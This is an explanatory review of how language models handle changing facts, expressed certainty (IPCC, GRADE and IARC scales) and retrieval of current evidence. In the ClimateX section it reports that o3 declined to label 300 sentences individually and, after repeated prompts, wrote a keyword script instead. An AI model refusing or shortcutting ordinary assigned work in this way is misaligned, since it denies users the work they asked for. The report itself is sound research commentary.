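Some training data may be later than the assumed cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that a model's knowledge can end in stages, so the training data may include a few reports of a change that happened after that date. This could explain some successes near the cutoff, but hardly those involving changes two or three years later.

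A simpler explanation is that the probe estimates how likely a change is. Football coaches lose their jobs more often than companies change owners. Suppose half the questions concern coaches and half concern owners, and the answer has changed for 80% of the coaches and 20% of the owners. A classifier that uses only the type of post, with no information about the particular coach or owner, would rank a changed question above an unchanged one in 64% of pairs and tie in another 32%, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

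The year can also still help the probe. For Llama 2, the restricted set spans several years, and a post is more likely to have a new holder by the last year than by the first. The probe scored highest on Llama 2, which has the widest span, and lowest on the three models with a June 2024 cutoff. This pattern would be expected if the probe used the year, but the later models also had fewer changed facts for a probe to learn from.

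The activations may also reflect when the model learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on six sets of facts, one after another, and a probe could tell facts in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. An office-holder the model learned about long ago is more likely to have left office. But ordinary training largely mixes old and new text, so this signal may be weaker outside the experiment.

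To rule out such explanations, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. They scored each model's activations with that model's own probe. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. They argue that only the models' internal knowledge could explain this, since the questions were the same.

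But the probes also differed, because each had learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff. If two probes read only the year in the question, one could learn to flag years after 2022 and the other years after 2024. The first would flag a question about 2023 and the second wouldn't, although neither would have detected anything about what its model knows. One of the comparisons also almost certainly included questions used to train the probes, because it used 985 questions and only a fifth of the 3,511, about 700, were set aside for testing.

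A better control would be a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text of the question. Ghosh and colleagues compared their uncertainty probes with this kind of classifier, and the probes often did no better. Elbadry and colleagues don't report such a comparison for theirs.

The evidence that the probe measures something other than confidence is stronger. Its scores had correlations of at most 0.20 with those of an uncertainty probe, and removing the directions for correctness and uncertainty from the activations barely affected its AUROC. The probes' weights also point in nearly perpendicular directions, with cosines of 0.14 or less, but this is weaker support because random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. However, a probe that detects the type of post or the year would also be independent of confidence.

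Even if the probe only estimates the risk of change, it could still help a system select answers to check. The models' answers don't seem to depend on this information. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a related direction from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed.

Another of their probes separated outdated answers from invented names, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99. This task doesn't require knowledge of the future, because the model either recalled a real former holder or made up a name. A developer could use such a probe to judge whether newer documents or a better model would fix an error. The result for Qwen 2.5 is uncertain, though, because that model gave only 18 outdated answers in the whole dataset.

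How far these results apply to science is unknown. A governor leaves office on a particular day, whereas scientists revise a carbon budget gradually and may disagree about the new figure. Elbadry and colleagues say that testing models on evolving scientific consensus would need new methods, and that their findings may not hold for the largest models.

### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

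A model doesn't need to detect each change if it can tell which period its knowledge covers and express doubt about anything later. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated American financial facts from 1999 to 2026. The set covers monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

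The model first chooses among four possible values, or three for interest-rate decisions. A separate question lists each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a best guess. Qian and colleagues exclude figures that a model could get right by repeating last month's value. They also give equal weight to rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates, because "unchanged" is right in 78% of months. This leaves 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

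GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the controlled facts but marked only 38% of the full set as known. It was right on 95% of the facts it marked as known and 61% of those it marked as unknown. These responses therefore gave some information about its accuracy but greatly understated how much it could answer correctly.

Qian and colleagues treat those denials as mistakes, but whether they are mistakes depends partly on wording. Someone who is 75% sure of an exchange rate could fairly say, "I don't know, but my best guess is 149.62." A model limited to the two options can't express that degree of confidence.

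For outdated answers, the more useful comparison is between facts before and after the point where a model's knowledge ends. Qian and colleagues estimate this point from the quarter in which accuracy drops towards chance:

| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claimed to know, all facts | Said it didn't know, before its knowledge ends | Said it didn't know, after its knowledge ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
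| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 57% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 60% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 22% | 78% |

GPT-5 answered "I don't know" for every controlled fact from after its knowledge boundary. However, about two thirds of its "I don't know" answers concerned facts from before the boundary, so they would be false alarms if used as a warning that a question is too recent. The figures imply an AUROC of 0.77 for this warning.

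Other models claimed to know facts from periods for which their answers were no longer accurate. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but the model kept claiming knowledge of facts until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. GPT-4o's gap was one quarter, or six under a different threshold for deciding when knowledge and claims end, so the exact lengths of these gaps are uncertain. Two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% right.

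Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date reduced its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 76% to 75%. The dates that van Adrichem and colleagues put in prompts had a similarly superficial effect.

FinDendro covers only finance, and models had particular trouble judging whether they knew exact figures such as share prices. Each question also names a month, so the right answer stays fixed. A model may recognize that it doesn't know the inflation rate for March 2026 but still answer confidently when someone asks for "the inflation rate" and means today's. Questions about vaccine advice or the carbon budget often omit the date too.

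### Conformal guarantees when the world changes

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate, and it doesn't require calibrated confidence. But as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, the guarantee requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not affect the probabilities. If answers change over time, the order of the examples matters and the guarantee no longer applies.

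Suppose a developer uses questions with known answers from 2024 to choose a confidence cutoff that keeps the right answer in 90% of sets. By 2026, 15% of the answers have changed. The sets still contain the right answer for 90% of the unchanged questions, but for only 20% of the changed ones, because the model gives the new answers little probability. The success rate is now

$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.795$$

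The system's stated figure is still 90%. Readers can't detect the drop from its output, because the model, the cutoff and the sets have not changed.

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a limit on the damage for a variant that scores each example using the earlier ones:

$$P(\text{right answer in set}) \ge 1 - 2\alpha - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}(P_i, P_{n+1})$$

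Here α is the chosen failure rate, n is the number of past examples, P<sub>i</sub> is the distribution from which example i came, and P<sub>n+1</sub> is the distribution for the new question. The total variation distance between them, d<sub>TV</sub>, is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. It ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. If 15% of the answers have changed since the developer collected the examples, the distance is 0.15. With α = 0.1, the formula then guarantees only 1 − 0.2 − 0.3, or 50%.

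That is a worst case, and actual performance may be much better. The larger problem is that calculating the distance requires knowing how many answers have changed, which the developer doesn't know.

Barber and colleagues reduce the loss by giving some calibration examples, such as recent ones, more weight. This helps with gradual change if experts keep supplying new questions and answers, but not with a guideline revised after all the calibration examples were written.

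The guarantee can also fail for reasons other than the passage of time. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) used conformal prediction to filter claims in models' answers. When a small Llama model scored the claims and the calibration questions came from a different source, the guarantee often failed on all three datasets. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the models' settings, such as the numerical precision of their weights. Tests under the original settings substantially overstated reliability under the new ones. Companies' updates to their models can also affect calibration, as Meyer and colleagues warn, so a developer may need to recalibrate even if no fact has changed.

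### Classifying questions by how fast their answers change

A system can check whether a question is of a kind whose answer tends to change, instead of looking for signs of change in the model's confidence. Pletenev and colleagues built a classifier for this from 4,757 questions, most of them from users of an AI chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer is stable and "mutable" if it changes, and GPT-4.1 translated the questions so the set covers seven languages.

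The classifier had an average F1 score of 0.91 on the test questions. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The best general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.88, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, and random guessing would score 0.64. Recognising changeable questions is therefore fairly easy, even for models that give outdated answers to them.

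Across 11 models, perplexity and token entropy correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.35) with whether a question's answer could change over time. GPT-4o's decisions to search the web had correlations of at least 0.66, compared with at most 0.36 for any uncertainty score. OpenAI's product apparently already took the type of question into account, although the experiment can't show how.

The classifier was least accurate on questions with superlatives. It labeled "Which tea is the healthiest?" as having a fixed answer and "What is the oldest currency?" as having a changing one. It wrongly flagged stable questions about twice as often as it missed changing ones. In a system that looks up every flagged question, a wrong flag leads to an unnecessary search, while a missed question may get an outdated answer.

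A classifier that identifies answers that could change may not identify which ones have changed. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose a classifier flags 300 as changeable, including all 100 whose answers have changed. The model is right on 95% of the 700 unflagged questions and 78% of the flagged ones. Using these two percentages as the model's confidence raises the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.50 to 0.69. But the model's confidence is still 78% on the 100 questions whose answers have changed, where it is right only 45% of the time.

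The results on real questions were also mixed. Pletenev and colleagues report that changeability, alone or combined with an uncertainty score, gave the best result in 16 of 18 comparisons. But changeability alone was no better than chance at predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B was right, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. Adding it to average token entropy raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 on one test set and left it at 0.59 on another. Most questions in these sets have stable answers, so the sets are a weak test of a method meant for questions whose answers change.

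A yes-or-no label also treats a weekly flu count and a guideline that lasts ten years as the same. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) instead uses twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". For 28% of its 4,031 questions, the rate of change itself varies. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and then stay the same for years. Public health advice can also change much faster during an epidemic than between epidemics.

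The finer classes are hard to predict. Without examples in the prompt, the best of six models chose the right class 40% of the time. When neighbouring classes also counted as correct, the best score was 76%. The labels are uncertain because they come from Llama 3.3 70B, which classified each question 13 times. People who checked a sample of 240 questions agreed with Llama's class 76% of the time. Piryani and colleagues labelled a question as having a variable rate of change if Llama's 13 replies differed, so some of these labels may reflect the model's inconsistency.

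### Discounting confidence by age

If the typical lifetime of an answer is known, a system can reduce its confidence as the answer gets older. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running AI agents, does this for facts in an agent's memory:

$$\text{confidence}_t = \text{confidence}_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Here t is the age of the fact and h is its half-life, the time after which confidence has halved. Springdrift's default is 30 days. For medical guidelines, Shekelle and colleagues' estimate that half are outdated after 5.8 years suggests a much longer half-life. An answer that had 90% confidence when its guideline was new would have, two years later,

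$$0.90 \times 2^{-2/5.8} \approx 0.71$$

With Springdrift's default half-life, the same answer's confidence would fall almost to zero, so the choice of half-life matters far more than small errors in the original confidence.

The formula assumes that a fixed share of the surviving guidelines becomes outdated each year, about 11% with this half-life. But Shekelle and colleagues also estimated that a tenth of guidelines were outdated after 3.6 years, whereas the formula predicts 35%. Guidelines seem to last well at first and then go out of date faster. A Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of about 4 fits this pattern and both estimates, and it gives a confidence of 0.89 after two years instead of 0.71. That figure is also rough because it relies on only two points from a small study, but it suggests that the simple discount is much too severe for new guidelines.

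*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) found the opposite pattern in other kinds of information, using 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. In nearly every group, the longer a fact had lasted, the less likely it was to be replaced soon. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception. Facts also go out of date at different rates. For example, a genetic test may still be valid after five years, while a blood pressure reading may be outdated after a day. When Karhade used age to rank facts for retrieval, applying a single decay rate to all of them performed 18 times worse than ignoring age.

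Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the original 90% is the chance that the answer was right when the guideline appeared. If a developer measured that 90% against a recent answer key, it already reflects some errors due to age, and the discount counts them twice. The formula also assumes that an outdated guideline always makes the answer wrong, but a guideline can need a major update while the recommendation in question still holds.

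Lowering confidence based only on a guideline's age can't distinguish between guidelines of the same age. If one of two guidelines from 2024 has since been replaced, answers based on either one still get the same reduction. In the example of 1,000 questions, lowering the confidence of every answer from 90% to 71% would leave the ranking at chance and raise the calibration error from 0 to 0.19.

The formula must also use the guideline's age, not the model's. A model with a 2026 cutoff may repeat advice from 2019. Counting from the cutoff would leave its confidence close to 90%, whereas counting from 2019 would reduce it to 39%. When an answer comes from stored knowledge, the system usually can't determine which date to use.

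## How scientists grade certainty and whether models reproduce it

Climate scientists and epidemiologists grade the certainty of their findings because even a new finding can rest on weak evidence. A model that repeats a finding with the wrong grade misleads its reader, even if the finding is current.

### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two scales that IPCC authors still use to grade certainty. One, the confidence scale, has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence should rise with both, but no formula turns the ratings into a level, so two teams may give the same combination different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors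 report those two ratings instead of a confidence level.

The likelihood scale expresses probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

AR6 uses both scales in its sentence on equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gives a best estimate of 3 °C "with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C (high confidence)". "Likely" means that the true value has at least a 66% chance of being between 2.5 and 4 °C, so the chance that it falls outside that range could be as high as about a third. "High confidence" describes the evidence and agreement behind that statement and is not a second probability.

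AR6 also gives a "very likely" range of 2 °C to 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. The evidence is therefore weaker against very high sensitivity than against very low sensitivity.

A finding graded high confidence can still be revised. The IPCC's 2013 assessment gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with high confidence. Its next assessment, AR6, halved the width of that range and again assigned high confidence. A model that gives the 2013 range "with high confidence" reports what scientists thought in 2013, and a reader can't tell from the grade that the range is out of date.

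A missing grade can be hard to interpret. Authors may state a finding as plain fact if the evidence is overwhelming, as AR6 does when it calls human influence on warming unequivocal. If they give a likelihood without a confidence level, the implied confidence is high or very high.

### Disagreement over what the terms mean

Before 2010, the IPCC defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "medium confidence" as about 5 in 10. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the 2010 guidance kept the words but dropped the numbers after outside reviewers objected to assigning subjective probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. Text with the old definitions is still online, so a model may have learned both the old and new meanings.

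IPCC authors disagree about how confidence relates to likelihood. In interviews for Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, some treated the two as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgment about how good a likelihood estimate is.

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC experts in 2018 and asked for the range of probabilities that each phrase conveyed. They counted a range as correct if it fell within the official one:

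| Phrase | Official range | Experts' ranges that fell within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The test is strict, since an expert who answered "60 to 90%" for "likely" would fail it. When a phrase included "medium confidence", experts moved their ranges towards 50%, as if weaker evidence made the outcome less certain. The guidance defines "likely" as at least 66% at every confidence level, so these shifts counted as errors, although they are a sensible way to treat an estimate based on weak evidence.

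*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) shows that the IPCC combines probabilities of different kinds in its likelihood ratings. For human-caused warming by 2010–2019, AR6 used three studies with 90% ranges of 0.89–1.17, 0.92–1.30 and 0.94–1.22 °C. One was Bayesian, so its range has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the study's starting assumptions. Another used classical statistics, whose 90% ranges contain the true value in 90% of repeated uses. The IPCC took the narrowest range that covered all three, rounded to tenths of a degree, and called the result, 0.8–1.3 °C, "likely".

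Dethier concludes that a likelihood term expresses only how well a claim fits the evidence according to the best available method. The example also shows that 66% is a minimum, so a model that translates "likely" as "a 66% chance" probably understates how sure the scientists were about this range.

The IPCC has not replaced the 2010 system. Its *Background material* (2026), written for a February workshop on assessment methods, still cites it. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how authors might use systematic reviews and AI. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) propose basing confidence levels on systematic reviews, which would make the reasons for each level easier to trace.

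### Grades for medical evidence and cancer hazards

In medicine, WHO and many other bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five problems:

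- a risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistent results
- indirect evidence, for instance from a different group of patients
- imprecise estimates
- signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished

Reviewers can raise the grade of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. Suppose three small trials find that a drug shortens flu by a day, but the patients knew which treatment they were getting. Reviewers might take off one level for bias and another for imprecision, which leaves low certainty.

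A GRADE certainty rating describes how close the true effect probably is to the estimate, so evidence that a drug does nothing can be rated high-certainty. GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the patient would probably die without it. A model therefore makes an error if it paraphrases "strong recommendation" as "strong evidence".

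The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of WHO, sorts chemicals, foods, infections and jobs by the evidence that they can cause cancer:

| Group | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic |
| 3 | Not classifiable |

IARC's groups grade the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not the size of the risk. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in Group 1 because the evidence is convincing for both, although smoking causes far more cancer. The groups also change. IARC listed coffee as a possible cause of bladder cancer in 1991 and moved it to Group 3 in 2016. In 2019 it abolished Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic".

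### Scoring epidemic forecasts

Researchers can soon check a forecast of next week's hospital admissions against the actual count, but they can't directly check whether "medium confidence" was the right label. Forecasters usually publish a median and several intervals. Interval coverage is the share of past intervals that contained the outcome, so a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals have 90% coverage. Coverage alone doesn't reward precision, since a forecaster could reach 90% by making most intervals far too wide and a few far too narrow.

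The weighted interval score takes both into account. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome y with probability α, the interval score is its width plus a penalty for missing:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l - y,\; 0,\; y - u)$$

The full score combines K such intervals with the error of the median m:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

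Lower is better. Suppose a forecast has a median of 1,000 admissions, a 50% interval of 900 to 1,100 and a 90% interval of 700 to 1,400, and the actual number is 1,200. The 50% interval misses by 100 and scores 200 + 4 × 100 = 600. The 90% interval contains the outcome and scores its width, 700. The total is

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{0.5 \times 200 + 0.25 \times 600 + 0.05 \times 700}{2.5} = 114$$

A second forecaster with the same median but narrower intervals, 980 to 1,020 and 950 to 1,050, would get a worse score of 178 because the score penalizes false precision. If 1,000 people had been admitted, the narrow forecast would have scored 6 and the wide one 34.

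Even this score depends on when the count is taken. If late reports raise the count from 1,200 to 1,300, the first forecast's score worsens from 114 to 174.

### Predicting hidden IPCC labels

*CLIMATEX* is the main test of whether models can reproduce how certain scientists are. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) searched the IPCC's three main AR6 reports for complete sentences ending in a confidence label in brackets and found 8,094. They set aside 300 for testing: 50 labelled "low", 100 "medium", 100 "high" and 50 "very high". They left out "very low" because it hardly appears in the reports. The test gives a model each sentence without its label, and the model must choose the label that the IPCC gave it.

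Always answering "high" would score 33%. In June 2023 GPT-4 scored 44.3%, or 47.0% with four solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored about 42–43%. Its ratings tracked the true labels about twice as closely for the report published before its training cutoff as for the two published afterwards. This difference suggests it partly remembered the first report, though the three reports also cover different subjects.

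Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |
| Keyword script written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best setting | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on ClimateX | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 88.3% |
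| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

With 300 sentences, each score has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over 2023's GPT-4 is too small to count as progress. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), which tested four OpenAI models on ClimateX, reports a best accuracy of 51.33%, also within that margin.

The o3 model declined to label 300 sentences one by one and, after repeated prompts, wrote a short keyword script instead. It labeled sentences "high" if they contained "very likely", "medium" for "suggest" and "low" for "unlikely". The script contains no information about the climate, but its score came within eight points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

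Lacombe and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019 with 355 million weights, to predict labels, using the other 7,794 sentences. Its score likewise suggests that a sentence's wording and topic reveal a good deal about its label, and a model can use these clues without judging any evidence.

### Overconfidence at the bottom of the scale

Lacombe and colleagues report that models consistently overstate certainty, especially for statements labelled "low" or "medium". They convert the labels to numbers, from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", and compare averages. The 2023 figures for GPT-4, with examples in the prompt, and for the three non-experts were:

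| IPCC label | GPT-4's average | Non-experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 rated low-confidence statements a full level too high and very-high-confidence statements a full level too low. Any rater who can't tell the labels apart and stays near the middle of the scale will produce this pattern. GPT-4's average rating over all 300 sentences was 1.60, against a true average of 1.50, so it was only slightly overconfident overall.

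Some models clearly overrate the certainty of statements. In the 2025 study, Llama 3 70B rated them 0.44 of a level too high on average, compared with only 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The compression still harms readers. GPT-4 recognised only 5 of the 50 low-confidence statements. Someone who relies on such a model will hear that both tentative findings and some of the best-supported ones are moderately certain.

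### Longer reasoning and the IARC test

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can limit its length. Lacombe and colleagues varied the limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy on ClimateX was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a limit between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The model's overstatement of certainty rose from 6% to 21.3% as the limit increased from 0 to 384 tokens.

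The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that more reasoning consistently impairs calibration. It comes from a single model, the rise from 41.7% to 45.0% is within the margin of error, and accuracy recovered at the longest reasoning limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had the best accuracy without search and hardly any bias. The results do show that extra reasoning doesn't supply missing knowledge of what the IPCC decided.

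In a test outside climate science, Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 1,053 agents from IARC's list. It scored 66.9% without reasoning and about 62% with it. These scores are much higher than those on ClimateX, but IARC places nearly half of its agents in Group 3, so always answering "Group 3" would score nearly 50%. The list is also short, public and widely copied, which makes it easy to memorise.

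Reasoning raised the model's overstatement on this test from 15.6% to 35.6%. Overstating here, though, means assigning an agent to a group with stronger evidence of a cancer hazard than its actual group. "Not classifiable" often reflects a lack of adequate studies, so it is not quite the lowest level on a scale ending in "carcinogenic".

### Finding a label and judging the evidence

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models mainly lack access to the right evidence and judge it well once they have it. A simpler explanation is that the search found the correct labels, since the AR6 reports are online and each test sentence appears there with its label at the end. Lacombe and colleagues don't report blocking those pages.

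Looking up the label is the right method for a user who wants to know what the IPCC concluded, but it doesn't show how well a model would grade a new finding that the IPCC has never assessed.

Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, tested that skill more directly by supplying the evidence and hiding the label. Lu looked for AR6 sections that set out evidence over several paragraphs and end with a conclusion, and extracted 612 conclusions labelled "low", "medium" or "high". The evidence for each averaged about 1,650 tokens. In a comparison condition, models saw only the conclusion and the name of its section:

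| Model | Accuracy with evidence | Accuracy without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |
| Always "high" | 55% | 55% |

The evidence raised every model's accuracy by 7 to 17 points. The best model still reached only 66% when choosing among three labels, whereas Gemini with search reached 89.3% when choosing among four. The comparison is rough because the models and sentences differ, but it supports the suspicion that search mostly retrieved the labels.

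Lu describes the reasoning models' scores without evidence as substantially better than always answering "high", although their accuracy is only two or three points higher. Accuracy understates the difference, because a constant answer of "high" never identifies a weak finding. On macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.54 without evidence and 0.65 with it, compared with 0.24 for the constant answer.

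Even Lu's test is easier than real assessment, because IPCC authors had already selected and summarised the studies. Their summaries may also hint at the certainty grade through phrases such as "some studies find". A model working from the original papers would have to judge their quality itself.

In a further task, models wrote their own conclusions with confidence levels, and GPT-4o graded how appropriate those levels were, giving average marks between 4.87 and 4.98, apparently out of 5. The same models matched the IPCC's label only about two thirds of the time at best, so the near-perfect marks suggest that GPT-4o is a poor judge of scientific confidence.

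### Predicted labels and the model's own confidence

Lacombe and colleagues call the match between a model's labels and the IPCC's "calibration", but this match doesn't measure whether the model's own confidence tracks how often it is right. A model could, for instance, assign a 95% probability to the claim that AR6 reports low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones.

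To test calibration, researchers would also have to ask the model for the probability that each predicted label is correct. The bias figure doesn't measure calibration either. A model that swapped "low" and "very high" throughout but got everything else right would have a bias of zero, because the test contains 50 sentences with each label.

Choosing a label is also different from conveying the right degree of certainty in a written answer. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested models without search on real users' questions about climate change. It found that the best models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, often showed PhD-level understanding, but that 10% to 25% of the references were fabricated. The study did not compare the certainty of the answers with IPCC labels. However, its climate scientists noticed that the grading guides drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro could reproduce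 the overconfidence of the published literature, which over-represents positive findings.

The published ClimateX scores stop at models from 2025, several generations behind those now in use, so 48.7% is weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer models would also be graded against labels from 2021 and 2022, which Lacombe and colleagues call a "moving target". *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 governments considered four timetables for the next assessment, all of which put its first report in April or May 2028. They postponed the decision again in December, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Until that report appears, a model that correctly recognises that the evidence for a "medium confidence" finding has grown stronger since 2021 will be marked wrong for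 answering "high".

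## Retrieving current evidence and judging whether it still applies

Web search can find the IPCC's certainty labels because they appear in a fixed set of reports. Answers about the carbon budget or a childhood vaccine are harder to look up because the web holds several versions from different years, and the older ones look as official as the newest. A retrieval system has to find the current version, and the model then has to use it.

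### Where old documents get in

Suppose someone asks how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit and stay within 1.5 °C. A chatbot with web search works through five steps, and an outdated figure can get in at any of them:

1. The model writes a search query. If it searches for "AR6 remaining carbon budget", it will find the 2021 figure of 500 GtCO₂ and may miss the yearly updates.
2. A search program ranks pages by how well they match the query. Old pages often match as well as new ones.
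3. The model reads the results. It may see only the short extract, or snippet, under each link, or a saved copy of a page that has since changed.
4. The model writes an answer from what it has read and from its stored knowledge, which may disagree.
5. It attaches citations, which may not support what it wrote.

For the ranking step, many search programs convert the query q and each passage d into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare them by cosine similarity:

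$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The score rises as the two texts get closer in meaning, but it doesn't account for dates. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 to 60 days. A question about the limit scores almost the same against both versions.

An AI search service can answer from a saved copy of a web page even after fetching a newer version. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested what these services do when a page changes between two questions about it. OpenAI's service fetched the new version during the second question but still answered from the old one about 60% of the time. Anthropic's service never did this, and xAI's rarely did. A reader who checks an answer based on the old version will find different text on the page.

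Models can also search without opening any of the pages they find. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) used 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including 62 from American drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got 23% of open questions right from memory and 93.5% with its own web search, but it opened no page in 54% of its searches. When asked in August whether Alex Chriss ran PayPal, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

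Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same saved search results. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Harder questions could explain part of that difference, but a direct test on 50 claims about athletes is more convincing. Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed none of the outdated claims when the right page was in its prompt, but endorsed 14 when it had to find that page itself. It opened no page in any of those 14 cases.

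### Same-day news and older disputes

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well search works for very recent facts. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots, drawn from that day's BBC News stories in six languages:

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Answers with at least one citation |
|---|---|---|
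| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

Turning off web search lowered the models' accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. Multiple-choice scores overstate how well the models answer. On one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% with multiple choice to about 70% when the models had to answer in their own words. Frequent citation did not indicate quality, since GPT-5 cited a source in nearly every answer but ranked fifth.

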